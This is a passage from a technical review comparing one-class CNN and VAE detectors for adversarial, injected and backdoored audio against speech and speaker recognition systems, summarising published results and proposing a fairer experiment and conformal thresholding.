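Chettri and colleagues used CQCCs, which are derived from a constant-Q spectrum, where each band's width is proportional to its frequency. With 12 bands per octave, a band at 100 Hz is about 6 Hz wide and needs a window of about 168 milliseconds, while a band at 6,400 Hz is about 381 Hz wide and needs only 2.6 milliseconds. At high frequencies, the spectrum therefore preserves the timing of a click but blurs the pitch of a faint whistle.

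Nielsen and Tan (2022), in *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition*, tested whether mel spacing hides perturbations. They had noticed that perturbations stood out most at high frequencies, where speech is weak. They trained two-class CNNs on the white-box and black-box attacks from the experiment by Samizade and colleagues, using cepstra from several filter banks. One was an inverse mel bank, which has its narrow filters at the top. These are some of the AUCs, averaged over five runs:

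| Attacks in training | Attacks in the test | Mel | Evenly spaced | Inverse mel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | White-box | 0.941 | 0.961 | 0.980 |
| White-box | Black-box | 0.576 | 0.692 | 0.946 |
| Black-box | White-box | 0.527 | 0.625 | 0.672 |
| Black-box | Black-box | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.991 |

With mel filters, a CNN trained on white-box attacks did little better than guessing on black-box attacks. With inverse mel filters it detected them well, so the features caused much of the apparent failure to generalise. Detectors trained on black-box attacks still did badly on white-box ones. Nielsen and Tan cut the recordings into 512-millisecond blocks instead of padding them, so padding can't explain this, but differences in the target model and speech corpus might. The table is evidence of what each input preserves, but a one-class detector might make poorer use of it than a two-class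 CNN, which can learn from labelled attacks which frequencies matter.

The CNN detected white-box attacks better when it was trained and tested on the non-speech parts of recordings than on the speech parts, presumably because speech masks the perturbation. With inverse mel filters, the AUC was 0.993 on non-speech and 0.944 on speech. With ordinary mel filters, the figures were 0.970 and 0.833. Chettri and colleagues had good reason to trim silence from the ends of their recordings, but the same step could discard the clearest evidence of a perturbation.

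Background noise can reverse the ranking of the filter banks. With babble (many people talking) at a tenth of the speech's power, inverse mel filters had an AUC of 0.878 and mel filters 0.706. With kitchen noise at the same level, inverse mel filters had 0.562 and mel filters 0.692. Kitchen noise has a flatter spectrum, so it covers the high frequencies that the inverse filters rely on. In both cases the CNN had trained on the same kind of noise. When Nielsen and Tan trained on clean recordings and tested on noisy ones, the five filter banks they compared had AUCs between 0.682 and 0.753, and the inverse mel bank was no longer better than the mel bank. A detector trained on clean speech and installed in a noisy home would have a similar mismatch between training and use.

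Injected commands leave other traces. In an ultrasound attack the microphone receives (1 + m) cos(2πft), where m is the voice command and f is the carrier frequency. The amplifier's response is not linear, and *MetaGuardian* explains that it mixes these frequencies into components that resemble the command. If the response includes a squared term, its low-frequency part is

½(1 + m)² = ½ + m + ½m²

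The last term is a by-product that ordinary speech would not have. If the command contains tones at 300 and 330 Hz, the by-products lie at 30 Hz and between 600 and 660 Hz. Speech can mask the higher ones, and a filter that removes everything below 80 Hz discards the lowest. Resampling the detector's input to 16,000 samples a second removes another piece of evidence, a leftover of the carrier at 16 kHz. MicGuard gives its one-class network maps of local entropy, which don't depend on that leftover.

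The clearest sign of a laser attack may be a difference between microphones. *Light Commands* (2020) points out that sound reaches all of a device's microphones, whereas a single laser reaches only one. A detector that receives one channel can't make this comparison, but a single channel also contains some evidence. *Protecting Voice-Controlled Devices against LASER Injection Attacks* uses a wavelet transform to split recordings into frequency bands, and a two-class SVM then classified 98% of 190 recordings correctly.

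Pretrained speech models provide features that engineers did not design by hand. *Automatic speaker verification spoofing and deepfake detection using wav2vec 2.0* (2022) describes one such model. A CNN turns the raw waveform into one vector every 20 milliseconds, and a transformer then combines each vector with its context. The waveform includes phase, so the features can preserve it, but the training does not specifically encourage the model to retain faint noise. Wang and colleagues note that early layers encode acoustic detail, later ones encode phonetic classes and then word meaning, and the last layers return to phonetics and acoustics. Their CODA-OCC detector combines several layers. For synthetic speech, *Exploring Green AI for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2024) found the lowest average error with the second transformer layer, although most systems use the last. An SVM using the second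 layer had an EER of 0.90%. An early layer seems a sensible place to look for perturbations as well, but the experiment covered only spoofing.

### Activations inside the attacked model

A perturbation that people can't hear still has to change what the attacked model computes. Akinwande, Speakman and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Audio Adversarial Examples via Anomalous Pattern Detection*, searched for that change inside two speech recognisers, DeepSpeech and Lingvo. Their method needs only benign recordings:

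1. Run M benign recordings through the recogniser and store the activation (the output value) of every node in one layer.
2. Run the new recording and compute a p-value for each node, (b + 1)/(M + 1), where b is the number of benign recordings with an activation at least as high. With 800 benign recordings, an activation above all of them has a p-value of 1/801.
3. Sort the p-values. For each k, take the k smallest and compute k ln(1/α_k), where α_k is the largest of them.
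4. Use the highest result as the anomaly score. The researchers considered only p-values below 0.5.

The Berk–Jones statistic, which tests whether p-values are evenly spread, reduces here to the formula in step 3. A layer with J nodes has 2^J subsets, but the highest-scoring one always consists of the k nodes with the smallest p-values, for some k. The program therefore has to try at most J subsets.

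Suppose a layer has 1,000 nodes. If a benign recording's p-values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, the highest-scoring subset is the 368 nodes with p-values up to 0.368, and its score is 368 × ln(1/0.368) = 368. Suppose a perturbation then raises the activation of 100 other nodes enough to push their p-values below 0.01, where there were already 10. Those 110 nodes alone score 110 × ln(1/0.01) = 507, so the total can exceed the benign score even if no single node is conclusive.

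The paper's abstract gives an AUC of up to 0.98 on two attacks, but the detector came close to that figure on only one of them. That was a widely used white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner on DeepSpeech, where the AUC was 0.973 for recordings from Common Voice and 0.982 for audiobook speech. The AUC was 0.755 for the other, an attack on Lingvo that uses a model of human hearing to hide its perturbation. Each test had 90 or 100 attacks. The benign and adversarial recordings in the Common Voice test were imperfectly matched, because the benign ones came from the corpus's training set and the attacks from its test set.

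All three figures come from the best of four layers. On audiobook speech, the other three DeepSpeech layers had AUCs of 0.568, 0.527 and 0.038. An AUC of 0.038 means that attacks almost always scored lower than benign recordings, perhaps because the attack reduced activations in that layer and the p-values measure only unusually high ones. Akinwande and colleagues left the choice of layer to future work. A defender can fit the detector to any layer without attack examples, but can't tell which layer will work without them.

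### How stable the output is

An attacker tunes a perturbation precisely, so a small change to the recording can undo its effect. A real user's voice should remain recognisable after the same change. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *FraudWhistler*, used this difference to protect speaker-recognition systems. Their detector works as follows:

1. The speaker-recognition system scores the original recording.
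2. FraudWhistler makes eight distorted copies. Two have white noise at different levels, and two have coarser sample values. The other four have compression, added reverberation, short gaps in time, and missing frequency bands.
3. The system scores each copy, and FraudWhistler subtracts the original score.
4. FraudWhistler collects these differences, their mean, maximum, range and variance, and the gap between the two levels of the same distortion.
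5. A one-class SVM, fitted to these statistics for 700 benign recordings, accepts or flags the recording.

The team chose the distortions after trying 15 kinds on one type of attack. White noise worked best, lowering the similarity score, which ranges from −1 to 1, by 0.68 more for attacks than for benign recordings. The SVM was trained only on benign audio, but the team used attack examples to design its input.

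The main test used 300 benign recordings and 500 attacks, made with five methods, for each system. Besides verification, the team tested closed-set identification, which picks one of the enrolled speakers, and open-set identification, which can also classify the speaker as not enrolled.

| Task | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Attacks that passed the detector and fooled the system |
|---|---|---|---|
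| Verification | 5.7% | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| Closed-set identification | 5.7% | 13.8% | 0% |
| Open-set identification | 7.3% | 6.0% | 1.6% |

The paper's headline accuracy of 98.7% comes from the last column, where an attack counts as defeated if the detector flags it or if it fails to fool the speaker-recognition system. In verification, FraudWhistler accepted 61 of the 500 attacks, but 49 of those would have failed anyway. The combined accuracy is a reasonable measure of the whole system's security, but it makes the detector look better than its miss rate does.

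For the physical tests, the team played attacks through a loudspeaker in a 6-by-7-metre room and recorded them on phones, varying the distance, the background noise and the phone. Accuracy by the same measure was at least 97% at every distance and above 96% on every phone. The measure was less informative with background noise, because at 60 decibels the systems resisted at least 95% of attacks without any detector. The team describes re-recording only attacks, so these tests don't show how often FraudWhistler would flag real users in the same room.

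An attacker who knows about the detector can try to make the perturbation withstand the distortions. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that louder perturbations succeeded more often, reaching about 75% once the speech had less than about 32 times the power of the perturbation. Louder perturbations are also easier to hear. Thirty-one volunteers judged 60 attacks, and the team reports a worst-case accuracy of 84%, at the loudness where the listeners and the protected system did equally well. That figure applies only if somebody is listening, which may not be true of an automated telephone line. All 60 recordings were attacks, so the experiment didn't measure how often the volunteers would mistake benign speech for an attack.

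### How certain the output is

Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer (2023), in *DistriBlock*, avoided distorted copies by using information that many speech recognisers already produce. At each time step the recogniser assigns a probability to every token (a character or part of a word) that might come next. The researchers expected attacks to make these probabilities less certain. One of their measures is the entropy,

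H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

DistriBlock calculates six measures from the token probabilities at each time step. One is entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread more evenly across tokens. It is 0.17 for four tokens with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and 1.28 if the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The other measures are the median, minimum and maximum probability, and two measures of how much the distribution changes from one time step to the next. DistriBlock summarises each measure over the recording by its mean, median, minimum or maximum, which gives 24 possible scores.

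Only the simplest version trains on benign audio alone. It fits a Gaussian to one score on benign recordings and flags any recording whose score is improbably high or low under that Gaussian. A second version takes a majority vote among three to nine such classifiers, which the researchers chose based on their performance on 100 attacks. The researchers also trained a neural network on 80 attacks and 80 benign recordings to combine all 24 scores.

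The researchers tested seven recognisers across English, German, Italian and Mandarin, with 100 attacks and 100 benign recordings for each. These are the average AUCs of the Gaussian classifier that uses the mean of the median probability, and of the neural network:

| Comparison | Gaussian, benign training | Network, trained on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner attacks and clean speech | 0.989 | 0.989 |
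| Carlini–Wagner attacks and noisy speech | 0.970 | 0.952 |
| Attacks hidden with a model of hearing, and clean speech | 0.990 | 0.988 |

Training on labelled attacks brought no advantage here. The Gaussian classifier still benefited indirectly from attack examples, because the researchers used them to rank the 24 scores. The median's success surprised them. A plausible reason is that a confident recogniser gives nearly all the probability to one token, which leaves the median probability close to zero. Mean entropy, which a defender might have chosen without seeing any attacks, worked about as well.

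All of these attacks were targeted, meaning they forced a transcript of the attacker's choice. Untargeted attacks, which only make the transcript wrong, were harder to detect. The Gaussian classifier's average AUC was between 0.866 and 0.898 for two kinds of untargeted attack and 0.597 for a third, which often changed only a few words.

When Pizarro and colleagues designed attacks to keep the score close to its benign average, the Gaussian classifier's accuracy fell to 45.4% on an equal mixture of attacks and benign recordings, slightly worse than guessing. These attacks needed much louder perturbations, so the researchers filtered each recording to remove noise and compared the transcripts before and after, which raised accuracy to 92.4%. They had not designed the attacks to withstand the filtering, so an attacker who prepared for it might evade detection more often.

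### Backdoor triggers

*STEP*, the backdoor detector trained on benign audio alone, needs only the label that the protected model outputs, such as a speaker's name or a spoken command. It alters the recording in two ways and records whether the label changes. First, it applies 11 distortions that preserve the meaning, including noise, echo and changes of speed. These stop many triggers from working, so the label changes more often than it would for benign speech. Second, it mixes the recording with benign speech at three ratios, five times each. Mixing often changes the label of a benign recording, but a strong trigger continues to determine the output.

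A one-class SVM scores each set of results, and STEP combines the two scores, giving more weight to the one that varies less on benign recordings. If the variances are 0.01 and 0.04, for example, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The threshold also comes from benign recordings.

STEP had an average AUC of 0.979 and an average EER of 4.54% over seven kinds of backdoor. Its mixing and distortion tests complemented each other. When the trigger was a fixed tone, mixing alone had an AUC of 0.998 and distortion alone had 0.895. When the trigger was an emotional tone of voice, mixing alone had only 0.566 and distortion alone had 0.944. In a small physical test with 180 recordings, STEP detected every attack that still worked after playback. The developers did not test STEP against an attacker who knew about it.

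The distortion score can run in the wrong direction if programmers follow the paper's description literally. The paper codes each changed label as 1 and each unchanged label as 0, and uses a linear one-class SVM. With these features, the SVM's weights can't be negative, so more changes can only make a recording look more normal, the opposite of what STEP requires. The implementation presumably rescales the features or reverses the score, but the paper doesn't mention either. A defender can check the direction without attack examples by confirming that benign recordings with more label changes get higher anomaly scores.

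### Access and running time

A detector that uses only the sound can work without the protected model, and can even reject a recording before the model receives it. The others need at least some of the model's output:

| Detector | What it needs from the protected model | Extra runs per recording |
|---|---|---|
| Sound features | Nothing | 0 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | Activations in one layer | 0 |
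| DistriBlock | Token probabilities | 0 |
| FraudWhistler | Similarity scores | 8 |
| STEP | Labels | 26 |

A company that rents a speech model over the internet may receive only labels. FraudWhistler can work with labels alone, but in verification its false-alarm rate rose from 5.9% to 68.9% when accept-or-reject decisions replaced the similarity scores. STEP also works with labels but needs many more runs.

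DistriBlock added about 20 milliseconds per recording on a powerful graphics processor. Wang, Xu and colleagues report 3.4 milliseconds for FraudWhistler, but that covers only making the distorted copies and reaching a decision, not the eight extra runs of the speaker-recognition system. Each run takes about 179 milliseconds, so doing them one after another would add more than 1.4 seconds. Processing the copies together, as the STEP developers suggest for their 26 runs, would shorten the wait but not reduce the computation.

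Detectors that rely on the protected model may also need refitting when that model changes. STEP needs new benign statistics for each model. When FraudWhistler was trained with one speaker model and used with another without refitting, its accuracy stayed above 94% if the training model was ECAPA but was below 90% if it was GE2E, an older model. These figures again count attacks that failed on their own.

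## What experiments say about the two methods

No published study appears to have run a one-class CNN and a VAE on the same adversarial audio. In the closest direct test, which used images, Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SVDD and an ordinary autoencoder on 20 perturbed stop signs, and the two had nearly equal AUCs. The evidence for audio is indirect. Two studies compared VAEs with simpler one-class methods, another measured how much a CNN helps a one-class SVM, and two defenses against injected commands used different scoring methods.

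### VAEs and simpler detectors on the same recordings

*Comparing Unsupervised Detection Algorithms for Audio Adversarial Examples* (Choosaksakunwiboon, Pizzi and Kao, 2022) tests an autoencoder, a VAE, a one-class SVM and an isolation forest on attacks against speech recognition. None of the four was trained on adversarial examples.

An isolation forest picks a feature at random, splits the data at a random value of that feature, and repeats this until each example is alone. Unusual examples tend to be alone after a few splits. Suppose five recordings have the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 9.0 on some feature. A random split between 1.0 and 9.0 separates the last recording from the other four 96% of the time.

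The abstract reports that detectors such as the isolation forest worked against a simple attack, and that detectors such as the autoencoder had a high detection rate, with slightly more false alarms, against an attack that takes human hearing into account. It gives no error rates and doesn't single out the VAE for either attack. The study therefore supports training on benign audio alone, but it doesn't show that a VAE's latent distribution improves on an ordinary autoencoder. The isolation forest's success also suggests that a simple attack can be conspicuous enough for a detector with no neural network of its own to catch.

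Shi, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Audio Compression-Assisted Feature Extraction for Voice Replay Attack Detection*, give figures for a similar comparison on replayed speech. This is spoofing rather than adversarial audio, but every detector received the same features, which the researchers computed as follows:

1. Rebuild the recording with a vocoder, a program that resynthesises speech from properties such as its pitch and the broad shape of its spectrum.
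2. Compress the result with Opus, a codec common in internet calls, and decompress it.
3. Compute a spectrogram of the original recording and one of the processed version, average each over time, and subtract one from the other.

The vocoder and codec should preserve the words and the voice, so the difference should mostly be what the loudspeaker, microphone and room added.

The VAE had five linear layers in its encoder, five in its decoder, and only two latent variables. Its score was the reconstruction probability, averaged over ten latent samples. The one-class SVM used a Gaussian kernel. The third detector, AnoGAN, is a generative adversarial network. Its generator learns to produce realistic benign features from random numbers, while its discriminator learns to tell generated features from real ones. AnoGAN's score gives equal weight to how badly the generator matches a new recording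 and how unrealistic the discriminator rates the match.

All three learned from the ASVspoof 2019 collection, whose rooms and devices are simulated, and the test used the 2021 collection, recorded in real rooms. These are the EERs on the evaluation set:

| Features | VAE | One-class SVM | AnoGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocoder only | 24.73% | 24.21% | 24.20% |
| Vocoder and Opus, 16 kilobits a second | 23.40% | 22.75% | 22.71% |
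| Vocoder and Opus, 10 kilobits a second | 23.59% | 23.13% | 23.08% |
| Vocoder and Opus, 8 kilobits a second | 25.59% | 24.99% | 24.97% |

The VAE had the highest error in every row, by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. Adding Opus at 16 kilobits a second lowered the error of all three detectors by 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the choice of features mattered more than the choice of detector. The benefit disappeared at 8 kilobits a second, which the researchers attribute to the codec removing nearly all high frequencies.

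Shi and colleagues conclude that the one-class SVM and AnoGAN are better than the VAE, but their evidence is thin. On a second test set, with vocoder features, the three methods' EERs were within 0.03 points of each other. They report one EER per setting, without repeated runs, and a different random start could change a VAE's result by half a point.

Which model had the lower EER also depended on how the researchers varied the training recordings. When they boosted the high frequencies, the VAE's EER on the evaluation set fell to 24.14%, just below the SVM's 24.21%. When they altered the speed of the speech by up to 10%, the VAE's EER rose to 25.83%, while the SVM's was 24.15%. The VAE was therefore more sensitive to changes in the training data than the SVM.

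The VAE was also very restricted. It had only two latent variables, so all its copies lay on a two-dimensional surface, however many features the input had. Benign recordings differ in room, microphone and background noise, and two numbers may be too few to describe those differences. A larger latent space might have helped, but the paper reports only one size. Averaging over time had already removed any pattern that unfolds during the recording, so we can conclude little from the result about a convolutional VAE that receives a full spectrogram.

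The comparison doesn't include a one-class CNN either. AnoGAN has convolutional layers, but half its score comes from how well the generator reproduces the input, which makes it closer to a VAE than to Deep SVDD. The SVM drew its boundary around hand-designed features. Its ν setting was 0.5, the software's default, which allows up to half of the benign training recordings to fall outside the boundary. Using that boundary as the threshold would cause too many false alarms, which the EER doesn't show because it is calculated at a different threshold.

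### Adding a CNN to the boundary

Esposito (2023), in *Analysing and Preventing Self-Issued Voice Commands*, fitted one-class SVMs to plain spectrograms and to CNN features. A self-issued command is one that a smart speaker plays through its own loudspeaker and then obeys. An attacker could hide one in a radio stream, for example.

In the attack recordings, an Amazon Echo played audio that already contained a command. Ten recordings had a synthetic voice, ten had a human voice, and ten had adversarial noise, most likely hidden in a song. In the 40 benign recordings, a person in the room gave a command while the Echo played something harmless. Esposito trained the detectors on 20 benign recordings and 100 altered copies of them, then tested them on the other 20 benign recordings and 15 attacks. The one-class SVM gave these results:

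| Input | Benign recordings flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Mel spectrogram, 83,200 numbers | 20 of 20 | 0 of 15 |
| Features from ResNet-18, 512 numbers | 4 of 20 | 10 of 15 |
| Features from ResNet-152, 2,048 numbers | 11 of 20 | 4 of 15 |

With features from ResNet-18 and ResNet-152, pretrained CNNs with 18 and 152 layers, the SVM no longer flagged everything. But the average of its accuracies on benign recordings and attacks rose only from 50% to 57% with ResNet-18 and 59% with ResNet-152. An isolation forest accepted all 35 recordings with each of the three inputs. These results depend on each detector's default threshold. A detector that flags everything may still rank attacks above benign recordings, but the thesis doesn't report the AUC, which would show whether it did.

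In a second test, Esposito trained on 35 benign recordings and their altered copies. With ResNet-152 features, the SVM now caught 18 of 30 attacks and raised no false alarms. But only five benign recordings remained for the test, so this result is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 52%.

Features from a CNN trained for this task worked much better. With the original split, an isolation forest using those features caught all 15 attacks and flagged four of the 20 benign recordings. However, the CNN had been trained on labelled attacks, so the detector did not rely on benign audio alone. The results for the second split are even harder to interpret, because its 30 test attacks included the 15 used to train the CNN.

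It may also be impossible to tell whether some recordings are attacks from the microphone signal alone. A command in a synthetic voice is an attack if the Echo played it, but it may be legitimate if it came from a disabled user's speech device. Esposito's solution compares the microphone signal with the audio the Echo was playing, and its accuracy averaged 97% on the 35 test recordings. Its advantage comes largely from the second signal, which a one-class CNN with a better boundary or a variational autoencoder with better reconstruction would still lack.

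### Two systems against microphone injection

NormDetect and MicGuard offer larger tests, both on commands sent directly to microphones. Li and colleagues' NormDetect rebuilds the spectrum from stored benign codes, much as vector quantisation does, so an injected command should have a larger reconstruction error than ordinary speech. NormDetect is related to the VAE, but its published summary contains no mention of a latent probability distribution or random sampling, so its results can't be credited to those parts of a VAE.

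NormDetect had an average AUC of 0.9948 and an average EER of 2.23% over the 383,320 test samples from 24 devices. If a household gave 20 commands a day, a false-alarm rate of 2.23% would mean one false alarm about every two days. Li and colleagues found that attack patterns varied between devices, while benign recordings shared similar patterns in time and frequency. The low error supports their decision to model benign recordings, at least for ultrasound injection.

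MicGuard, by Liu and colleagues, uses a one-class CNN after a simple preliminary check:

1. Look for the straight line that a carrier leaves across a spectrogram. If there is one, reject the recording immediately.
2. Otherwise, divide the spectrogram into small overlapping patches and calculate the entropy of each, which is high when the energy is spread evenly over the patch.
3. Pass the resulting map of entropies through WideResNet50, a CNN that learned to recognise objects in photographs. Its weights stay frozen. MicGuard takes the outputs of four of its layers, brings them to the same size, and stacks them.
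4. Pass the stacked features through a second network, trained with Deep SVDD.
5. Score the recording by its distance from the stored features of benign training audio.

The first step of the published algorithm correlates each frequency row with a row of ones. The ordinary correlation coefficient is undefined when either row is constant, but cosine similarity would work. It gives 1 for a steady row such as (3, 3, 3, 3) and 0.5 for a single burst such as (0, 0, 12, 0). The check would also reject a harmless steady tone, so Liu and colleagues suggest letting users switch it off when they want to record one.

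The distance in the last step is the Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((t − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (t − μ))

where t holds the new recording's features, μ is the mean of the benign features, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A recording that differs from the mean by 2 in the first feature has a distance of 2, while one that differs by 0.5 in the second has a distance of 5. The plain distance of Deep SVDD would rank the two the other way round, if the centre were at the mean. MicGuard can therefore detect a small departure in a feature that hardly varies in benign audio.

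Liu and colleagues trained the detector on 2,438 clips from LibriSpeech, a public corpus of English audiobooks. The Mahalanobis distance requires inverting a covariance matrix, which is impossible when the matrix is estimated from 2,438 clips and there are more than 2,437 features. With more features, a defender would have to compress them or stabilise the matrix. More training audio might not improve accuracy much, since the gains were already modest beyond 70% of the clips.

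The test used recordings of 20 people giving commands to 16 devices, including phones, tablets, recorders and bare microphone sensors. It also used attacks that injected audio into the same devices by ultrasound, laser and electromagnetic waves. There were 31,844 benign recordings and 333,655 attacks. The average AUC was 0.988, and the averages for individual devices and attack powers ranged from 0.973 to 0.996. With other speech playing in the background at 70 decibels, the AUC fell to 0.959.

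These results are good, given that the detector was trained on audiobooks and tested on live commands. The plain one-class detector that Wang and colleagues trained on audiobooks flagged most YouTube recordings. Entropy maps may depend less on the speaker, room and microphone, but the two tests are too different to establish this.

The researchers also removed or replaced parts of MicGuard, which gives stronger evidence about what made it work:

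| Version | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waveform instead of entropy map | 31.92% | 25.89% | 73.58% |
| Ordinary spectrogram instead of entropy map | 31.60% | 23.03% | 76.22% |
| Entropy map, no Deep SVDD network | 6.87% | 7.11% | 92.91% |
| Entropy map, ResNet50 instead of WideResNet50 | 7.43% | 5.89% | 93.98% |
| Complete system | 0.90% | 0.60% | 99.37% |

Accuracy is a poor measure here because about 91% of the test recordings were attacks. A detector that flagged everything would have an accuracy of 91.3%, well above that of the version with ordinary spectrograms and only slightly below that of the version without Deep SVDD. The two error rates are more informative. Replacing ordinary spectrograms with entropy maps reduced their average from 27.3% to 0.75%, and adding the Deep SVDD network to a system that already used entropy maps reduced it from 7.0%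 to 0.75%. The second comparison is good evidence that one-class training can improve a frozen CNN's features for detecting injected audio.

MicGuard's training used only benign audio, but its design also involved attack recordings. To choose the entropy maps, Liu and colleagues compared three measures of entropy and picked the one that separated attacks from ordinary recordings most widely on a t-SNE plot, which shows data with many features in two dimensions. Such plots don't reliably preserve distances between groups, so this was a weak reason to prefer that measure.

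The full MicGuard system took an average of 231.4 milliseconds per recording on a phone, which is fast enough for some uses. On a graphics card, the carrier check reduced the average from 91.2 to 55.0 milliseconds in a test on attack recordings. The check saves time by rejecting some attacks before they reach the CNN. Ordinary speech still has to pass through the CNN, so a voice assistant that receives mostly benign commands would gain little or no speed from the check.

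### Why these figures do not rank the methods

Even in the published figures, which system did better depends on the metric. NormDetect has the higher average AUC, 0.9948 compared with 0.988. But the complete MicGuard system in the table above had a false-alarm rate of 0.90% and a miss rate of 0.60% at the same threshold. Raising the threshold would lower the false-alarm rate and raise the miss rate until they met, so the EER on those recordings must be between 0.60% and 0.90%, well below NormDetect's 2.23%.

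The wider range of attacks in the MicGuard test doesn't explain its lower AUC, because the average for ultrasound attacks alone is also 0.988. The devices, speakers, rooms and attack equipment also differed, and any of these could have affected the result. MicGuard's own results varied between tests. Its average miss rate was 0.113% when the researchers moved the attack equipment to different distances and angles, about a fifth of the 0.60% above. A difference of a percentage point between two papers is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

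Liu and colleagues compared the two systems only by properties such as the hardware and data they need and the attacks they cover, and did not run NormDetect as a baseline. They list NormDetect as requiring data from the device it protects, whereas Li and colleagues say their model doesn't rely on features or samples from specific devices. Running both systems on a new device would have tested that claim and the systems' accuracy.

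Differences in inputs also make the two methods hard to compare. NormDetect worked well with spectral features, but MicGuard's network did badly with ordinary spectrograms. Reconstruction may make better use of a spectrogram than a boundary does, or NormDetect's spectral features or test recordings may have made the attacks easier to detect. The published results don't distinguish between these explanations.

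### The two methods side by side

A VAE's reconstruction error can help an engineer locate an anomaly within a recording, a practical advantage that AUC doesn't measure. The error is a sum over every point in the spectrogram, so the engineer can plot the separate errors and see where the reconstruction is poor. A carrier line, for example, might appear as a row of large errors. The plot can mislead because loud or unusual benign sounds also produce large errors. A VAE's latent score doesn't show where an anomaly is. A one-class CNN could score each region separately if its features kept their positions in the spectrogram, but MicGuard computes only one distance per recording.

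The amount of computation a VAE needs depends on which score it uses. With the ten latent samples that Shi and colleagues used, calculating the reconstruction probability takes one pass through the encoder and ten through the decoder. If every pass takes the same amount of computation, that is eleven times as much as a one-class CNN with the same encoder needs. A score based only on the latent variables doesn't use the decoder, which removes most of the difference.

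| | One-class CNN | VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Benign audio, often with a CNN pretrained on other data; OC-CNN adds artificial noise | Benign audio |
| Anomaly score | Distance from benign features, or the probability that the features are noise | Reconstruction error, reconstruction probability, full bound or latent score |
| Computing cost | One pass through the CNN, plus a small calculation | One encoder pass, plus one or more decoder passes if the score uses reconstruction |
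| Locates the anomaly in time and frequency | Not with a single distance per recording | Yes, approximately, if the score uses reconstruction |
| Main weakness | Training may discard the details that distinguish an attack | The decoder may copy an attack as well as it copies benign audio |

### An experiment that could rank them

An easy first step would be to train both injection detectors, NormDetect's reconstruction model and MicGuard's one-class network, once on ordinary spectrograms and once on entropy maps, then test all four combinations on the same recordings. If both models improved greatly with entropy maps, the input would explain much of MicGuard's success. If one model outperformed the other on both inputs, that would be evidence for its scoring method.

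This still wouldn't compare one-class CNNs with VAEs in general, because the two systems use different networks. A fuller experiment would give both methods the same convolutional encoder, starting weights and benign training recordings. The researchers would train one copy of the encoder with Deep SVDD, one with OC-CNN's artificial noise, and one as the encoder of a VAE. Deep SVDD normally requires a network without bias terms, so they should remove these from every copy or use another safeguard against collapse.

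Comparing the VAE with an ordinary autoencoder that has the same layers would show whether the VAE's latent distribution helps. Comparing the one-class CNN with a one-class SVM on the encoder's initial features would show whether one-class training helps. Researchers should report all four of the VAE's scores, since it could do poorly with reconstruction error but well with the full bound.

The test should include both perturbations and injected commands, and each attack should be paired with a benign example that has the same speaker, words, device and room. If the attack reaches the microphone through a loudspeaker, the benign example should too, so that the detector can't identify the attack by the loudspeaker's effect on the sound.

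Attack examples can also influence a detector when they are used to choose its settings. The researchers could choose the latent size, the weight of the KL term and the CNN layers using one family of attacks, test on the others, and repeat this with each family in turn. They should train every model at least ten times with different random starts and report how much the results vary.

Researchers would set each detector's threshold on separate benign recordings, for instance to give a false-alarm rate of 1%, and then measure both error rates on the test set. Measuring a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 independent benign recordings. Recordings of the same person on the same device are not independent, so more would be needed in practice.

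Every detector would receive the same attacks, so the researchers could compare two detectors by counting the attacks that only one of them catches. If, out of 1,000 attacks, the one-class CNN alone caught 60 and the VAE alone caught 40, the CNN's miss rate would be 2 percentage points lower. But two equally good detectors would differ by at least that much in about 6% of such experiments. With 3,000 attacks and the same proportions, a difference that large would occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 experiments.

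## False alarms on benign audio

A threshold set on benign recordings controls the false-alarm rate only while new benign audio resembles those recordings. When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than detections.

### Setting a threshold from benign scores

People usually choose alarm thresholds by hand, according to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), which concerns false data from street sensors. A percentile is a better starting point. For example, the defender can score 1,000 benign recordings and set the threshold so that ten of them, or 1%, score above it. The network must not have trained on these recordings, because training lowers the scores of the examples it uses and would make the threshold too low.

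Conformal calibration adjusts the percentile for the limited number of recordings. The defender sets aside n benign recordings, and a new recording with score s gets the p-value

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1)

The detector flags the recording if p is at most α, the false-alarm rate the defender will tolerate. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that the chance of flagging a benign recording then stays at or below α, largely regardless of which model produced the scores. The same procedure therefore works whether the score is the distance from a one-class CNN's centre or a VAE's reconstruction error.

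The ten benign recordings in the first example scored 8, 11, 13, 16, 19, 22, 24, 29, 36 and 47. If a defender calibrates on them with α at 10%, a new recording that scores 41 has a p-value of 2/11, or 18%, and passes. One that scores 50 has a p-value of 1/11, or 9%, and the detector flags it. The threshold is 47, even though a threshold of 40 would flag exactly one of the ten calibration recordings, because a new benign recording is equally likely to take any of the eleven places in the ranking. It has a 1/11 chance of coming first and a 2/11 chance of coming in the top two. Ten recordings are too few to support a false-alarm rate below 9.1%. A rate of 1% requires at least 99 recordings, and a rate of 1 in 100,000 requires at least 99,999.

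This argument assumes that the calibration recordings and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. This holds if they are drawn independently from the same source, but not if the microphones were replaced after calibration.

Even with exchangeable recordings, the guarantee holds only on average. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) notes that it doesn't hold for a particular calibration set or within a sub-population. With 999 independent calibration recordings and α at 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score. The actual false-alarm rate averages 1% over all possible calibration sets, but for about 95% of them it lies between 0.5% and 1.7%. The rate can also vary greatly between users. A customer with an unusually hoarse voice might trigger an alarm on every call while the rate across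 all customers stays at 1%.

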